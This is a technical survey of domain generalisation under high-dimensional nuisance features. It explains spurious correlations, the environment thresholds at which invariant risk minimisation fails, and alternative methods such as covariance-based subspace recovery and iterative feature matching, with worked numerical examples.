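# Domain generalisation when nuisance features are high-dimensional

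## What a high-dimensional nuisance is

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on sources absent from the training data. The sources might be hospitals, cameras, countries or years. A model can do well on fresh data from its training sources and still fail on a new source, because some of the patterns it relies on hold only in the training sources.

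*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the stock example of a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The classifier can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) A neural network trained on the pool scored 0.931 on new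 images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the gap between hospitals was responsible by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the pneumonia rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the network fairly clearly relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia.

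### Environments, nuisances and features

An environment is one source of data with its own distribution; "domain" means the same thing. A nuisance is a variable that affects the input and is correlated with the label, but whose relation to the label changes between environments. The landscape behind the cow is one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, write the joint distribution of label y, nuisance z and input x in environment D as

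p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y).

Only the middle factor depends on D. Camels are equally common everywhere, and a camel on grass looks the same everywhere, but the share of camels that stand on grass varies. The definition also requires p_D(z | y) to be positive for every label and every nuisance value. This condition, called overlap, means that every background can occur with every animal. Real sources fit this definition less neatly. The hospitals above, for example, differed in much besides their scanners.

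A spurious feature is an input feature that carries the nuisance, such as the greenness of the lower half of the picture, and so predicts the label only in some environments. An invariant feature, such as the shape of the animal, has the same relation to the label in every environment. Raw inputs do not always divide neatly into these two kinds. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, the first input is y − z plus noise and the second is y + z plus noise, where y is the label and z is the nuisance. Neither input is invariant, but their sum is because the nuisance cancels.

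Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and chooses the model f that minimises the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), over the n training examples. Pooling discards information about how the data differ between sources. Suppose 80% of cows stand in pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but mixing the two sets in equal parts leaves a single rate of 85%, which looks dependable.

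There are two families of remedy. The first enforces invariance across environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, seeks a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Methods in this family need several environments that differ in the right way, but they don't require the nuisance to be specified. The second family, covariate adjustment, removes the correlation between nuisance and label by weighting, grouping or conditioning on the nuisance. It can work with a single source of data if the nuisance, or a good proxy for it, has been measured and overlap holds.

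### Many weak pixels

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal odds. Let the background consist of d pixels, each drawn independently from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With η = 0.1, a pixel is on average slightly brighter behind a cow than behind a camel, but the standard deviation of the noise is ten times η. The best guess from a single pixel is its sign, which is right with probability Φ(0.1), or about 54%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

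The sum of the pixels has mean dηy and standard deviation √d, so the signal grows in proportion to d and the noise only in proportion to √d. The sign of the sum matches the label with probability Φ(η√d), which is 84% for 100 pixels and 99.7% for the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image.

Suppose next that the animal's shape, as far as a network can detect it, gives the right answer 95% of the time in every environment, with errors unrelated to the background. The most accurate rule adds the log-odds from each piece of evidence. The shape contributes ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, for or against "cow". The pixels contribute 2η times their sum, which for 784 pixels averages 2η²d, about 15.7, in favour of the true label. The pixels' average contribution exceeds the shape's once there are more than about 147 pixels.

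This rule correctly classifies 99.9% of images from the training environment, compared with 95% for the shape alone, and ERM with a log loss and enough data will approach this rule. The average loss doesn't reveal that the pixels are unreliable. In an environment where the background has no relation to the animal, the rule's accuracy falls to 68%. Where the relation reverses, so that the pixel means become −ηy, it falls to about 1%. The shape alone would still be 95% accurate in both environments.

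*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model to study adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause errors. The paper's version has one feature that agrees with the label y with probability p, say 0.95, and d weak features drawn from N(ηy, 1). Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy when η is at least 3/√d. An adversary who can shift every feature by 2η can turn N(ηy, 1) into N(−ηy, 1), which is the same change a reversed environment makes.

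They prove that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary data has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack. For p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data has accuracy of at most 19% under attack. The same reasoning applies when the environment changes. A picture of a cow with a clear shape but reversed background pixels is statistically identical to a picture of a camel with a misleading shape and normal pixels. Pictures with misleading shapes make up 5% of the training distribution, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of all pictures must get at least four-fifths of these right, which it does by relying on the pixels. It will therefore label most clear-shaped cows with reversed pixels as camels. More training data from the same environment does not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

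Later theory supports this. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, in the models it analyses, entirely to non-robust features, which a small perturbation can overturn. These features are a problem when they are also useful for prediction, and many weak pixels are both.

So far the shape has been an imperfect predictor of the label, so a classifier can predict better by also using the background. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) treat this as one failure mode and note that it vanishes as the noise in the invariant feature goes to zero. In an appendix example modelled on one by Tsipras and colleagues, they show that a high-dimensional spurious feature causes failure even when the invariant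 feature is perfect. In this example, the shape always equals the label, and each of D background pixels is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label a little more than half the time.

The problem here comes from the choice among rules that all fit the training data perfectly. The max-margin classifier is the linear rule that separates the two classes by the widest gap. With enough pixels, their sum alone classifies every training image correctly, by a margin that grows with √D, where D is the number of pixels, so putting weight on the pixels widens the gap. If each pixel agrees with the label with probability above 1/2 + c/2, the length of the vector of pixel weights is at least c√D/2 times the weight on the shape. For 10,000 pixels that each agree with the label just over 55% of the time, and a training set of a couple of thousand images, that factor is at least 5.

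When the background is a single feature, either grass or sand, and shape predicts the animal perfectly, a few training pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass are enough to make the max-margin rule ignore the background in the simplest version of the problem. Using the background would reduce the margin on those pictures. The rule loses this reason to ignore the background when it consists of many weakly predictive pixels. Every picture still has some pixels that point to the wrong animal, but the background as a whole doesn't do so in any training picture.

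### Four things "high-dimensional" can mean

Two datasets recur in this literature, and both have a nuisance that appears simple. Arjovsky and colleagues made ColoredMNIST by turning pictures of handwritten digits into a two-class problem (0–4 against 5–9), flipping a quarter of the labels at random and colouring each digit red or green. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

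*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

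Whether either nuisance counts as high-dimensional depends on what one counts.

**The number of pixels** is the most visible quantity but, taken alone, often the least informative. If the 784 weak pixels all share the same noise, as they would if the background were one uniform tint, adding them up achieves nothing, and accuracy stays at 54% however large the picture. If the noise in any two pixels has correlation ρ, the accuracy of the sum is Φ(η√(d/(1 + (d − 1)ρ))). With ρ = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that is 62%, about what ten independent pixels would give, and further pixels add almost nothing. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the pixel count usually greatly overstates the evidence in a background.

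A large number of inputs can still make the invariant direction hard to find, even when the nuisance is very simple. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct data with a single invariant direction hidden among many inputs, plus one added input that carries the nuisance. With two environments and a moderate number of samples, exhaustive search can identify the invariant direction. But any fast algorithm that found it with that many samples would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be intractable. The result concerns worst cases and depends on that assumption.

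**The nuisance dimension** is the number of independent directions in which the spurious features vary. It is one for the uniform tint and 784 for the independent pixels. The dimension matters most for methods that enforce invariance, because they can discard a spurious direction only if its relation to the label changes across the training environments.

Zhou and colleagues make the requirement precise in a linear model with Gaussian data. They first measure how different the environments are by the largest gap between any two of them in the mean of any one spurious coordinate. This gap can be large even when the environments hardly differ in other directions, so for full recovery they also examine the matrix Σ(μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments, where μₑ is the vector of spurious means in environment e. Its smallest eigenvalue is positive only if the environments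 differ along every spurious direction. Two environments differ along only one direction, and a hundred near-copies of them add little more. One direction is enough if a new camera reverses all 784 pixels together, but if each pixel's relation to the label changes separately, two environments leave many combinations of pixels that look stable and are not.

**The number of distinct nuisance values** matters most to covariate adjustment. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each combination of label and nuisance value, which makes four groups for Waterbirds. In a supplementary experiment on photographs of faces, they used five yes-or-no attributes and a two-valued label, which makes 64 groups. Ten such attributes would make 2,048 groups, and the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would average just over two per group. A continuous nuisance doesn't divide the data into groups, so one has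 to use a model to estimate the probability of the label given the nuisance. Puli and colleagues face this problem with chest X-rays, because they use the parts of the image outside the lungs as the nuisance, and practically every image has a different nuisance value.

**The total label information in the nuisance** is how well all parts of the nuisance together predict the label. In the example with independent pixels, it depends only on η²d. One pixel with η = 2.8 predicts the label as well as 784 pixels with η = 0.1, and if η = 1/√d, the accuracy is 84% for any number of pixels. The total determines how heavily a classifier trained for accuracy relies on the background, and how rare the informative exceptions are, meaning the pictures whose background predicts the wrong label. They make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, but only about 0.3% of pictures with 784 independent pixels at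 η = 0.1. Weighting needs a lot of data when these exceptions are so rare.

These counts can differ greatly for the same nuisance. A plain grass-or-sand background may fill thousands of pixels, but it takes two values and varies in one direction, and a person can record it at a glance. The backgrounds in Waterbirds vary slightly more than their two-valued annotation captures, since no two lakes look the same, but most of the correlation between background and label presumably still comes from the single contrast between water and land.

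A scanner's signature can be spread across much of an image. Zech and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital an image came from, and they were right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The networks relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. But when the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient images from emergency-department images without a single error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored one maker's images with inverted brightness and distinctive text. Masking the token or correcting the inversion would each remove one cue and leave others.

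Tissue slides seem to be a similar case. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, a classifier that grades how abnormal cells look dropped from an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.71 to 0.39 on the middle grade when the slides came from a second scanner. Greyscale versions also did worse on the low and middle grades, though some did better on the severe grade, so colour is probably only part of what the scanner changes.

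Yet the hospital variable takes only three values in Zech and colleagues' data. A nuisance can be simple to record and still affect the data in many directions. A new hospital also adds a value absent from the training data, whereas a new photograph of a cow will usually show grass or sand, which the training data already includes.

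## Invariant risk minimisation with too few environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares environments to work out which features to discard, so its success depends heavily on how many environments there are and how many ways the spurious features can vary. For linear models, the theory gives an exact threshold for the number of environments, and few real datasets with a high-dimensional nuisance are likely to reach it. In medical imaging, for example, a scanner can alter an image in many ways at once, yet most studies pool data from only a few hospitals.

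### The objective

Let h be a representation, meaning a function that turns an input into features, and let w be a classifier that acts on those features. Write Rₑ(w∘h) for the average loss of the two together in environment e. IRM, as Arjovsky and colleagues defined it in 2019, is the problem

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘h) over h and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of h has a lower loss than w.

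Minimising the sum of risks favours accuracy, as in ERM, but the resulting predictor can still rely on features whose relation to the label changes across environments. The constraint is meant to exclude those features. It is not enough alone, because a representation that discards all information about the input also satisfies it.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a regression. The target is y = x₁ + noise, and a second input is x₂ = y + separate noise, so x₁ is a cause of the target and x₂ is an effect. Both x₁ and the noise in y have variance σ², which differs between environments, while the noise in x₂ always has variance 1. In every environment, the best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁ itself. The best prediction from both inputs puts a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1) on x₂, which is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. No single pair of weights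 is optimal in both environments, so a representation that passes on both inputs unchanged violates the constraint, while one that passes on only x₁ satisfies it. ERM keeps x₂ because using it lowers the loss.

Solving this problem directly is hard, because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. A convex loss has zero slope at its minimum, so the slope of the loss with respect to w shows whether w is optimal. Any rescaling of w can also move into h, which lets them fix w at the number 1 and treat h as the whole predictor. The practical version, IRMv1, is

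minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(h) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·h) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over h.

λ controls how strongly violations of invariance are penalised. A more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, behaves badly near the solution. If h multiplies x₂ by a small factor c, the best classifier compensates with a weight proportional to 1/c. The distance therefore grows as c approaches zero, then falls abruptly when c reaches zero and the representation drops x₂.

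For a linear predictor, the slope condition gives one equation per environment. Two environments therefore give two equations for what may be hundreds of weights, so a large family of solutions usually remains.

### What the original paper claimed

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for the linear case, where the target depends linearly on some hidden invariant features and the d observed inputs are a linear mixture of those features and spurious ones. The representation h is a linear map of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. Given more than d − r + d/r training environments, any such h that satisfies the constraint in training also satisfies it in every other environment. The training environments must differ in a sufficiently general way, so two random halves of one dataset would not count as two environments.

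With 784 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs at least 853 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 1,567.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem "pessimistic" and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that, in such problems, only the invariant features can give the same best prediction in two different environments. For non-linear representations, they hoped that each new environment would again remove one degree of freedom, but they could not state a suitable condition and prove it. They also claimed that IRM extrapolates. In the regression above, IRM's predictor works at any noise level, whereas a method that minimises the worst loss over the training environments works well only for noise levels between those it trained on.

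The guarantee has two weaknesses. It depends on the number of inputs, which can far exceed the nuisance dimension. It also gives a sufficient number of environments without showing that fewer would fail.

### Environments against spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, addressed both points for classification. In their model the label y is +1 or −1, with the same odds in every environment. The label then determines the means of two sets of hidden features:

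z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μₑ, σₑ² I).

The invariant features z_c have the same mean and variance in every environment. The spurious features z_e have d_e dimensions, and their mean vector μₑ and variance σₑ² depend on the environment. The observed input x is a mixture of z_c and z_e, and both could in principle be recovered from it. The background of 784 weak pixels fits this model, with d_e = 784 and every entry of μₑ equal to 0.1. Each of the E training environments provides unlimited data, so no failure can come from a shortage of examples.

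When the mixing and the representation are both linear, the outcome depends on whether E exceeds d_e. To see why, write the representation as h(x) = A·z_c + B·z_e, where A and B are matrices. IRM succeeds if B is zero. For two Gaussian classes with means m and −m and a shared covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights 2Σ⁻¹m. The constraint requires one set of weights β to be the best in every environment, which means that

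(σ_c² AAᵀ + σₑ² BBᵀ)β = 2Aμ_c + 2Bμₑ for every e.

Suppose the spurious features are equally noisy in every environment. Then only the last term varies between environments, and subtracting one environment's equation from another's leaves B(μₑ − μₑ′) = 0. The representation therefore has to discard every direction in which the spurious means of two training environments differ.

With E environments, there are at most E − 1 linearly independent differences between the means. If E is greater than d_e and the means are in general position, these differences span all d_e spurious directions, so B must be zero. Zhou and colleagues express the same requirement through the smallest eigenvalue of their matrix of differences. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove the result for unequal variances, under a mild condition on how the variances relate to the means.

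If E is at most d_e and the means μₑ are linearly independent, there is a unit vector p for which p·μₑ takes the same non-zero value in every training environment. With equal variances, the spurious feature p·z_e then has the same relation to the label in all of them, so the same weight on it is optimal in each and the invariance constraint holds. (With unequal variances, p·μₑ must instead be proportional to σₑ².) The feature also helps predict the label, so adding it to the invariant features lowers the loss in every training environment. Even with perfect optimisation, the solution with the lowest loss therefore uses spurious features.

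In this model, if the means are linearly independent whenever E is at most d_e, the best invariant predictor is the minimiser of the IRM objective only when E > d_e. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, call the nuisance directions that survive "pseudo-invariant features" and try to remove them by also penalising how much information the representation keeps about the input.

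### An example with two environments

For example, two spurious features might have unit variance and a mean vector of (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 2) in the other. The first feature alone is 98% accurate in the first environment and no better than chance in the second, so it is unstable. The same is true of the second feature with the environments swapped.

Their sum looks stable because, along the direction p = (1, 1)/√2, the mean is √2 and the variance is 1 in both environments. In both, the best weight on this feature is 2√2 and its accuracy is Φ(√2), or 92%. In a new environment with mean (−2, 0), the mean along p is −√2 and the accuracy drops to 8%.

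Add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common. The accuracies are then:

| Spurious mean | Invariant feature alone | Direction p alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), training | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| (0, 2), training | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| (−2, 0), new | 84% | 8% | 28% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last column because it satisfies the invariance constraint and has the lowest training loss. Linear ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments learns the same predictor, so the constraint makes no difference here. The two spurious features play symmetrical roles in the pooled data, so ERM weights them equally, which gives the direction p.

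Adding the environment with mean (−2, 0) to the training set makes p violate the constraint, because the best weight along p is 2√2 in two environments and −2√2 in the third. Any other direction (a, b) would need 2a = 2b = −2a, which only a = b = 0 satisfies. With three environments and two spurious dimensions, IRM has to drop both spurious features.

A third environment can rule out p only if its mean lies off the straight line through (2, 0) and (0, 2), because every point on that line has the same component along p, √2. An environment with mean (1, 1), for example, would not rule out p.

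Rosenfeld and colleagues also checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on new data from the training environments. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when they reversed the spurious means. With more than six, IRM behaved much more like the best invariant predictor, but training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

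### Predictors that use only spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the problem can be much worse than a slight use of spurious features, which would do little harm. When E is at most d_e and the means are linearly independent, there is a predictor that satisfies the constraint and ignores the invariant features completely. If the labels are not too unbalanced, this predictor makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every environment where its feature has a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than the invariant features combined. In the example, these ratios are √2 for the direction p and 1 for the invariant feature.

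With unit variances, the strength of the surviving direction is the distance from the origin to the line through the training means or, with more environments, to the plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through them. Each new environment in general position adds a dimension to this surface and usually brings it closer to the origin. The distance reaches zero once the surface fills the whole space.

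In simulations with randomly drawn means and unit variance, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the strength of the spurious-only predictor was close to √(d_e − E), where d_e is the number of spurious dimensions and E is the number of environments. This predictor kept its advantage until there were about d_e − d_c environments, where d_c is the number of invariant dimensions. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, it would take about 90 environments for the invariant features to become the better predictor, and 101 before IRM is sure to discard the spurious ones.

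The result is similar for the weak-pixel background. Suppose that each of the 784 pixels has its own mean in each environment, drawn independently around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With E environments, the squared distance from the origin to the surface through their mean vectors is about (785 − E)(0.01 + 0.01/E). With 100 environments, the pixels still provide a feature that satisfies the constraint and is 99.6% accurate in training. Its accuracy does not fall to 95%, the accuracy of the animal's shape, until there are about 515 environments.

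If the pixel means instead rise and fall together, the theorem's assumption of linearly independent means fails. Two environments with different means are then enough for IRM to stop using the pixels.

### Non-linear representations

IRM works in the linear case when there are enough environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this does not hold for non-linear representations, and support the claim by constructing a predictor that appears invariant in training.

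The construction uses a fact about high-dimensional Gaussians. A draw from a d_e-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance almost always lies at a distance of about √d_e from its mean. A ball around the mean with a slightly larger radius, √(ε·d_e) for some ε > 1, therefore contains nearly every draw. The share outside is at most

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For 784 dimensions and ε = 1.5, the radius is 34 and the share outside is at most about one in 40 billion.

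Each training environment has one such ball around μₑ and another around −μₑ, to cover both labels. When an input's spurious features fall inside any of the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Otherwise, it also outputs the spurious features, and the classifier gives them the weights that ERM would. This predictor is identical to the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. Its IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the square of the tiny share of data outside the balls, so only an enormous λ would make the penalty noticeable. It can also predict better than the invariant predictor on that share, so its objective value may even be lower. Telling the two predictors apart would take a number of examples exponential in d_e.

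If a new environment's spurious mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e from the centre of every ball, almost all of its inputs fall outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM's. With ten training environments and δ = 3, less than 0.05% of inputs fall inside a ball. For the same values, the predictor's error rate is above 97% if the spurious features also strongly indicate the wrong label in the new environment and the training environments are similar enough for ERM's weights to work in each.

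This shows that there is a bad predictor that scores well on the objective. A neural network may not learn anything like it, because the predictor has to change its behaviour at the edge of each ball. The distances are also large, since a separation of √d_e means that the average coordinate has shifted by about one standard deviation of its noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that environments whose means vary this much in every dimension would routinely be that far apart. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, observe that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

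The weak-pixel background is different because its mean vector has a length of only 2.8, and if the relation to the label reverses exactly, the new mean sits at the centre of one of the existing balls. The predictor would then use only the invariant features, as it should. The non-linear theorem is therefore a warning about strong spurious features that move a long way, but doesn't settle what happens with many weak ones.

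### Objectives that inherit the problem

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several variants of IRM proposed in 2020. Risk extrapolation (REx), for instance, penalises the variance of the losses across environments. In the two-environment example, the combined predictor has the same loss in both environments, so this penalty is zero whatever its weight. The argument works for linear models whenever the spurious features are equally noisy in every environment. If they are not, a slightly different direction, with p·μₑ proportional to σₑ, has the same error rate in every training environment, so the penalty is again zero when REx uses error rates as its losses.

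The non-linear construction needs no change. Its predictor differs from the invariant one on only a tiny share of the training data, so that share adds very little to the variance of its error rates. Variants that penalise the standard deviation instead of the variance have the same weakness.

A more flexible classifier on top of the representation would not help in the linear example either, because the direction p and the label have the same joint distribution in both training environments. No method that compares only p and the label across those environments can find a difference.

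### How far the results reach

Arjovsky and colleagues reported that two environments were often enough, and it is not obvious how to reconcile this with these theorems. Part of the explanation is probably that their nuisances were simple. In ColoredMNIST, the colour varies in one direction and there are two training environments. There are more environments than nuisance dimensions, so success is roughly what we would expect from the linear theorem, although the data are not Gaussian and the network is not linear.

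The synthetic regressions in "Invariant Risk Minimization" are a harder case, with ten spurious inputs and only three training environments. The original theorem would require at least 13 environments for a representation of rank 10. IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the problem. However, a single number per environment, the noise level, controlled how all ten spurious inputs related to the target. Greater accuracy than ERM also doesn't show that IRM removed the spurious inputs entirely.

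Kamath and colleagues give a more general reason why two environments can be enough. They consider inputs that take finitely many values and environments that vary smoothly (technically, analytically) with some set of parameters. Almost any two distinct environments then identify all the invariant predictors, provided that IRM allows any classifier on top of the representation and has unlimited data. This result is compatible with the linear threshold because finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, which makes an accidental match between two environments very unlikely. With continuous features, one can rotate the direction p until the environments match.

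The same paper shows that IRMv1 can fail even when the environments identify the invariant predictors. Its example has two binary inputs. One differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment, and the other, the spurious one, differs 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Kamath and colleagues compare squared losses (halved, by their convention) in an environment where the spurious input differs from the label 90% of the time. The loss is 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for the version of IRM that IRMv1 approximates, in which the classifier is a single number.

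Adding environments does not fix this failure, because for a given predictor the slope condition is a linear equation in the rate at which the spurious input disagrees with the label. A predictor that satisfies it at two rates therefore satisfies it at every rate, even if the predictor is not fully invariant. The bad solution remains however many training environments with rates below 28% are added. The nuisance here is very simple, so the failure comes from restricting the classifier to be linear, not from the nuisance's dimension.

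Limited data cause a further problem, which Rosenfeld and colleagues deliberately leave out of their theorems. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which this version of IRM finds the right answer and changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, roughly as sampling noise might. After the change, no useful predictor satisfied the constraint exactly, and the method returned a predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such noise better, but there is no principled way to choose λ without data from the new environment.

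The linear threshold is also specific to this family of objectives, and other algorithms can recover the invariant features from far fewer environments in closely related models. The threshold describes the lowest point of the objective, but training sometimes ends up elsewhere. In the six-dimensional simulation, IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that the bad solution is a single point in that case, which an optimiser can easily miss.

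Recent work still treats the choice of environments as the main difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original IRM paper, still defends the principle in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), where he argues that one should judge the truth of a statement by its invariance across relevant changes of environment rather than by its probability under a single distribution. The linear theorem implies that a method like IRM would need hundreds of such changes if the nuisance had hundreds of independent directions.

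## Recovering the invariant features from fewer environments

IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions, partly because of its objective and partly because of the data. Its constraint concerns only how features predict the label, so IRM does not use other changes between environments, such as a spurious feature becoming noisier. Methods that use those changes can find the invariant features with far fewer environments, sometimes only two. But if the environments differ only in the means of the spurious features, these methods have little else to use and also need more environments than spurious dimensions.

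### Subtracting means and covariances

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) replaces IRM's penalty with a short calculation. For two-class problems, it keeps the Gaussian model and notation of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The input is x = Az_c + Bz_e, where z_c and z_e are the invariant and spurious features, A and B are fixed matrices, and z_e has d_s dimensions.

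The mean-based version, ISR-Mean, averages the positive examples in each environment. With unlimited data, this average is Aμ_c + Bμₑ, where μ_c and μₑ are the positive-class means of z_c and z_e. The invariant term Aμ_c is the same in every environment, so the difference between two environments' averages is B(μₑ − μₑ′), which is purely spurious. ISR-Mean uses principal component analysis to find every direction in which the averages vary, discards those directions, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest.

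A set of E averages has at most E − 1 independent differences, so ISR-Mean needs at least d_s + 1 environments to expose all d_s spurious directions. IRM has the same threshold because both methods rely on differences between means. ISR-Mean is still easier to use because it has no penalty to tune, standard methods reliably solve each of its steps, and it needs no condition on the variances.

More classes reduce the number of environments needed. In the two-class model, the spurious means of the classes are mirror images, so also averaging the negative examples would add no information. If each of k classes has its own spurious means, each can supply E − 1 new differences. Wang and colleagues prove that d_s/k + 1 environments are then enough, with d_s/k rounded up. For 784 spurious dimensions, that is 80 environments with ten classes, compared with 785 in the mirrored two-class model.

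The covariance-based version, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments. The covariance matrix of the positive examples in environment e is σ_c²AAᵀ + σₑ²BBᵀ, and subtracting one environment's matrix from another's leaves

(σ₁² − σ₂²) · BBᵀ.

The matrix BBᵀ involves every spurious direction, so subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from the other's reveals all of them, whereas the difference between two means reveals only one. ISR-Cov keeps the directions in which the covariance difference is zero. It requires the spurious noise level to differ between the two environments but places no condition on the means. Every method needs at least two environments, because spurious features can't be distinguished from invariant ones within a single environment.

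In the earlier example, two spurious features have means (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 2) in the other. If all variances are 1 in both environments, the covariances are identical and ISR-Cov cannot distinguish the spurious features from the invariant one. If the spurious features instead have variance 4 in the second environment, the covariance matrices differ by 3 for each spurious feature and by 0 for the invariant feature, so ISR-Cov drops both spurious features.

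IRM still fails on these data. Adding the first spurious feature to four times the second gives a feature with mean 2 and variance 17 in the first environment, and mean 8 and variance 68 in the second. The best weight on this feature, twice the mean divided by the variance, is 4/17 in both environments, so the feature satisfies the invariance constraint, and using it lowers the training loss. The fourfold rise in variance shows that the feature is unstable, but the constraint doesn't test for this. Used alone, the feature is 69% and 83% accurate in the two training environments, and 31% accurate in a new environment with mean (−2, 0) and unit variance.

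ISR-Cov is more fragile with limited data. Wang and colleagues point out that when the two noise levels are close, sampling error can hide the difference between zero and non-zero eigenvalues. The problem grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, variances near 1 and 10,000 positive examples per environment, sampling error alone spreads the eigenvalues of the difference from about −0.8 to 0.8, enough to hide a 10% change in the spurious variance. Their more robust version of ISR-Cov repeats the calculation for many pairs of environments and averages the resulting subspaces.

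The result also depends on every spurious direction becoming noisier by the same amount. If a new scanner changed the noise in only ten directions, comparing it with the old one would expose only those ten. Images don't follow a linear model, so for real data Wang and colleagues apply the method to features from the hidden layers of a trained network.

### Matching features in stages

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, had earlier shown that the number of environments can grow with the logarithm of d_s. Two of them, Rosenfeld and Risteski, had also worked on the theorem that gives IRM's threshold. The new model lets the spurious features have a different covariance matrix in each environment:

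Σₑ = Σ̄ₑ + GₑGₑᵀ.

Here Σ̄ₑ can be any covariance matrix of bounded size, even one that an adversary chooses. Gₑ is a d_s-by-d_s matrix with independent standard normal entries, drawn afresh for each environment. This random term changes the spurious features differently in each environment and in all directions. The invariant features have the same mean and covariance in every environment.

Iterative feature matching (IFM) divides the training environments into small groups that don't overlap. In the first round, it looks for the largest set of perpendicular directions whose second moments, given the label, are the same in every environment of one group. (The second moments are the average products of pairs of features, so they reflect both means and covariances.) It projects the data onto those directions and discards the rest. The next round does the same to the remaining features with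 a new group of environments. IFM stops when only r directions remain, where r is the number of invariant dimensions, and trains a classifier on them. The user has to supply r in advance.

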